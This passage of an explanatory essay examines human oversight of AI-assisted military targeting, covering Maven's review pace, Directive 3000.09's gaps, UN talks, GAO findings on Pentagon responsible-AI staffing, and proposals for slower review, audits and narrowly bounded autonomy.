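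The 86 seconds is the average gap between one target and the next, though an article in War on the Rocks uses it as the time available for each targeting decision. It doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Staff had put many of the fixed sites on target lists long before the war, so their review could have taken hours or, as at Minab, relied on a record years out of date. One approval may also have covered several targets. But the count leaves out targets that reviewers turned down. If they refused one in three, they had to look at 1,500 to approve 1,000, and the single reviewer's time falls to 58 seconds per target.

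The 86 seconds are most relevant to anyone who must see every target personally, such as a commander who signs off on the whole list. Adding analysts doesn't give that commander more time.

The pace fell after the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That would give one reviewer a little over four minutes per target, or 84 minutes if twenty reviewers split the targets. Later targets did not necessarily get a better review, though, because fewer of them can have been checked before the war. Klare reports that Maven can take in damage assessments and produce a new target list within minutes.

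Maven also changes how many people handle each target. Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is about efficiency and doesn't show that the small cell made as few mistakes as the large one. The two also did not fight the same war.

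Much of the work that Maven removed was probably copying data between systems, but each person who copied an entry could also have noticed that it looked wrong. If ten people handle a target and each has a 10% chance of spotting a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 65%, compared with 10% for a single person. This overstates the advantage of a large cell, because people in a long chain tend to assume that someone else has checked, and several reviews failed to save the school in Minab. Still, a military that replaces 2,000 people with 20 loses some accidental checks and needs to add deliberate ones in their place.

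### A rule for weapons, and software that only recommends

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. People often assume that it requires a human in the loop, but it doesn't. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it doesn't define "appropriate". Set against the five conditions, its requirements are uneven:

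| Condition | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Time | No minimum time for a decision |
| Independent information | Data sources that staff can understand and audit, but no second source |
| Skill | Training in what the system can and can't do, including under enemy interference |
| Authority | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| No penalty for refusing | Nothing |

The directive also has a gap in what it covers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not reach software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, even though such software shapes the choice before any person sees it. The text mostly supports them. It excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which leaves out Maven because Maven doesn't fire anything. But it does cover weapons that fire only at targets an operator has picked, including any software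 in them that identifies or ranks possible targets. The rules on training and clear displays therefore apply to the battery's AI, which is part of a missile system. They probably don't apply to a ranked list on a staff officer's laptop, although the law of war applies to both and acting on either can kill the wrong people.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews of the new version, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement, so the 2023 version presumably still applies.

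NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision to the Pentagon's guidance on choosing targets that officials approved in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The chapter doesn't authorise anything today. According to a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, the document also warns forces against depending too heavily on AI output without human control. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this doesn't specify how much time or information that human has.

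### What countries have agreed

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly addresses automation bias. Countries that endorse it pledge to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to the bias. The declaration isn't legally binding. It also treats automation bias as a problem of skill, but the experiments with planted failures showed that training can make people check more without stopping them from following wrong advice.

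Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) notes that the draft text in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also mentions automation bias. The talks are held under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

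They settled on two more years of work. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have not decided whether it will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the outcome a significant achievement and the Red Cross regretting a missed opportunity. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, so a treaty could leave out software like Maven for the same reason that the American directive does.

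### Three people in ten posts

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes speed as the strategy's priority. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the people who are supposed to keep that effort responsible.

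The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the different parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of those parts told the GAO that working together could have eased problems they had during the gap. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage, but officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising.

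The auditors also asked officials about ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of them said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But without monitoring, a military could miss a drop in a system's accuracy, for instance after an enemy changes tactics, and the officer who approves the targets would be relying on an old error rate.

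The principles come from a 2021 memo, and the GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that a memo doesn't have the force of a department instruction. A project that ignores them may not be breaking any rule.

### Slow the machine down to the reviewer's pace

One response is to require human approval and accept the delay. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision-support software, with careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage and a named person accountable for each engagement. They also want legal reviews of the software and human-readable records of its reasoning.

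There would be enough time for this in planned strikes. If a review took ten minutes at each of three stages, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 people. A mobile missile launcher may have gone by the time the third reviewer looks, so the usual objection that an enemy with faster machines will win has some force there. It has very little force for a building that has stood in the same place for decades. A military could therefore set different deadlines for fixed and moving targets instead of reviewing them all as quickly as the fastest-moving ones require.

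Parts of the proposal are weaker checks than they seem. Naming an accountable person ensures that someone will answer for a mistake, but that person can do little to prevent it with 86 seconds per target. A reviewer can check facts in a written record of the AI's reasoning, but the record may not show why the AI chose the target.

### Judge earlier and audit afterwards

The article in War on the Rocks starts from the premise that no military can keep its present form of oversight and also get the full benefit of AI's speed. Its author wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must stay human, and to redesign the rest. British targeting doctrine already separates whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise. In the article's example, a commander responsible for many deaths is about to leave a compound close to an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful,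 but he is in secret talks about a ceasefire. Software could point out the cultural site and the talks in seconds, which would give the officer deciding on the strike more time to weigh them.

The author also proposes a second AI that argues against each recommended target while officers are considering it. Like the prompts described earlier, it would need its own sources, such as recent satellite images. If both AIs rely on a database that lists a school as a barracks, the second AI will have no evidence of the error.

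Judging sites earlier gives people more time, but those judgements become outdated. If one site in 1,000 passes into civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 sites that nobody has rechecked for ten years will contain about ten civilian ones. An expiry date would help by removing any site that nobody has checked recently. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts of roughly this kind before the strike on Minab, so an expired entry would have to block a strike rather than just produce another warning.

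Audits have limits as well. A separate team could study a random 50 of the 1,000 targets in depth before the attack. It would be almost certain to find at least one error if 100 of the targets were wrong, but would have about a 40% chance if ten were. A sample like this would expose a system as inaccurate as Lavender reportedly was, but would often miss a handful of old mistakes. Audits after a strike can find the cause of a particular error. The article cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what analysts had seen and assumed. But these audits come too late for the people who died, and they help the next crew only if it gets to read them.

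The author acknowledges other difficulties: AI may determine which options a commander sees, questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saves, and automation bias may grow as the AI improves. The author treats these as problems for designers to solve, which is reasonable for a research programme. But militaries are already using the systems, and nobody has yet shown that the redesigned oversight catches more mistakes than the old kind.

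### Let the machine act within narrow limits

Sometimes a person has too little time for their approval to be a useful check. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". One of his examples was a planned space-based interceptor that would hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before it releases decoys. If detecting the launch took 30 seconds and the interceptor needed 50 to reach the missile, a person would have ten seconds to decide, using only the sensor data the machine already had.

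The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment and an operator can step in to stop them. People still make the important judgement, but in advance, when they decide what the system may shoot at, where and for how long.

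Kahn gives an example from flying in which it is safer for the pilot not to intervene. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot must not touch the control stick, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and a correction by the pilot makes a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible. However, a catapult launch is almost the same every time, and no enemy is trying to disguise the aircraft.

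For the battery, a sensible limit might allow automatic fire only at objects that plunge steeply at several times the speed of sound, which no airliner does. The operator would still decide whether to fire at drones. Such a limit depends on the radar and the rules that apply it, and both can be wrong, as the Patriot's two mistakes in 2003 showed. The operator's power to step in may not help much either. If the system fires ten seconds after it picks out a target, and the operator needs eight seconds to understand the screen, the operator has two seconds to stop it.

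The limits may also not stay narrow. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that he said people must first be confident it will strike only where they intend. That confidence requires a lot of testing. By the earlier calculation, showing that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 engagements takes about 3,000 consecutive engagements without a mistake, and the count has to start again for each new kind of target.

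### Stop counting on approval

Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

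Keating cites the Chinese ship and Gaza as cases where people were in the loop and mistakes still got through. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, told him that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

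Kahn agrees that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security, but she isn't arguing for less human responsibility or for keeping AI out of war. She wants militaries to focus on testing, training, doctrine and organisation, where they have more control over their users than any company has over its customers. The GAO found that the Pentagon has left most of the posts in its responsible-AI division empty, which casts doubt on this hope.

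Abandoning human approval altogether would also remove a check that sometimes works. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, and Petrov distrusted his computer. If a system picks the wrong target 10% of the time and hurried reviewers catch one in five of those errors, 8% of its recommendations are errors that still get through. If better data and testing halved the system's error rate, the figure would fall to 5% without reviewers and 4% with them. The reviewers in this example are worth keeping, but having them does harm if the people responsible for the data and testing become less careful because they expect reviewers to catch their mistakes.
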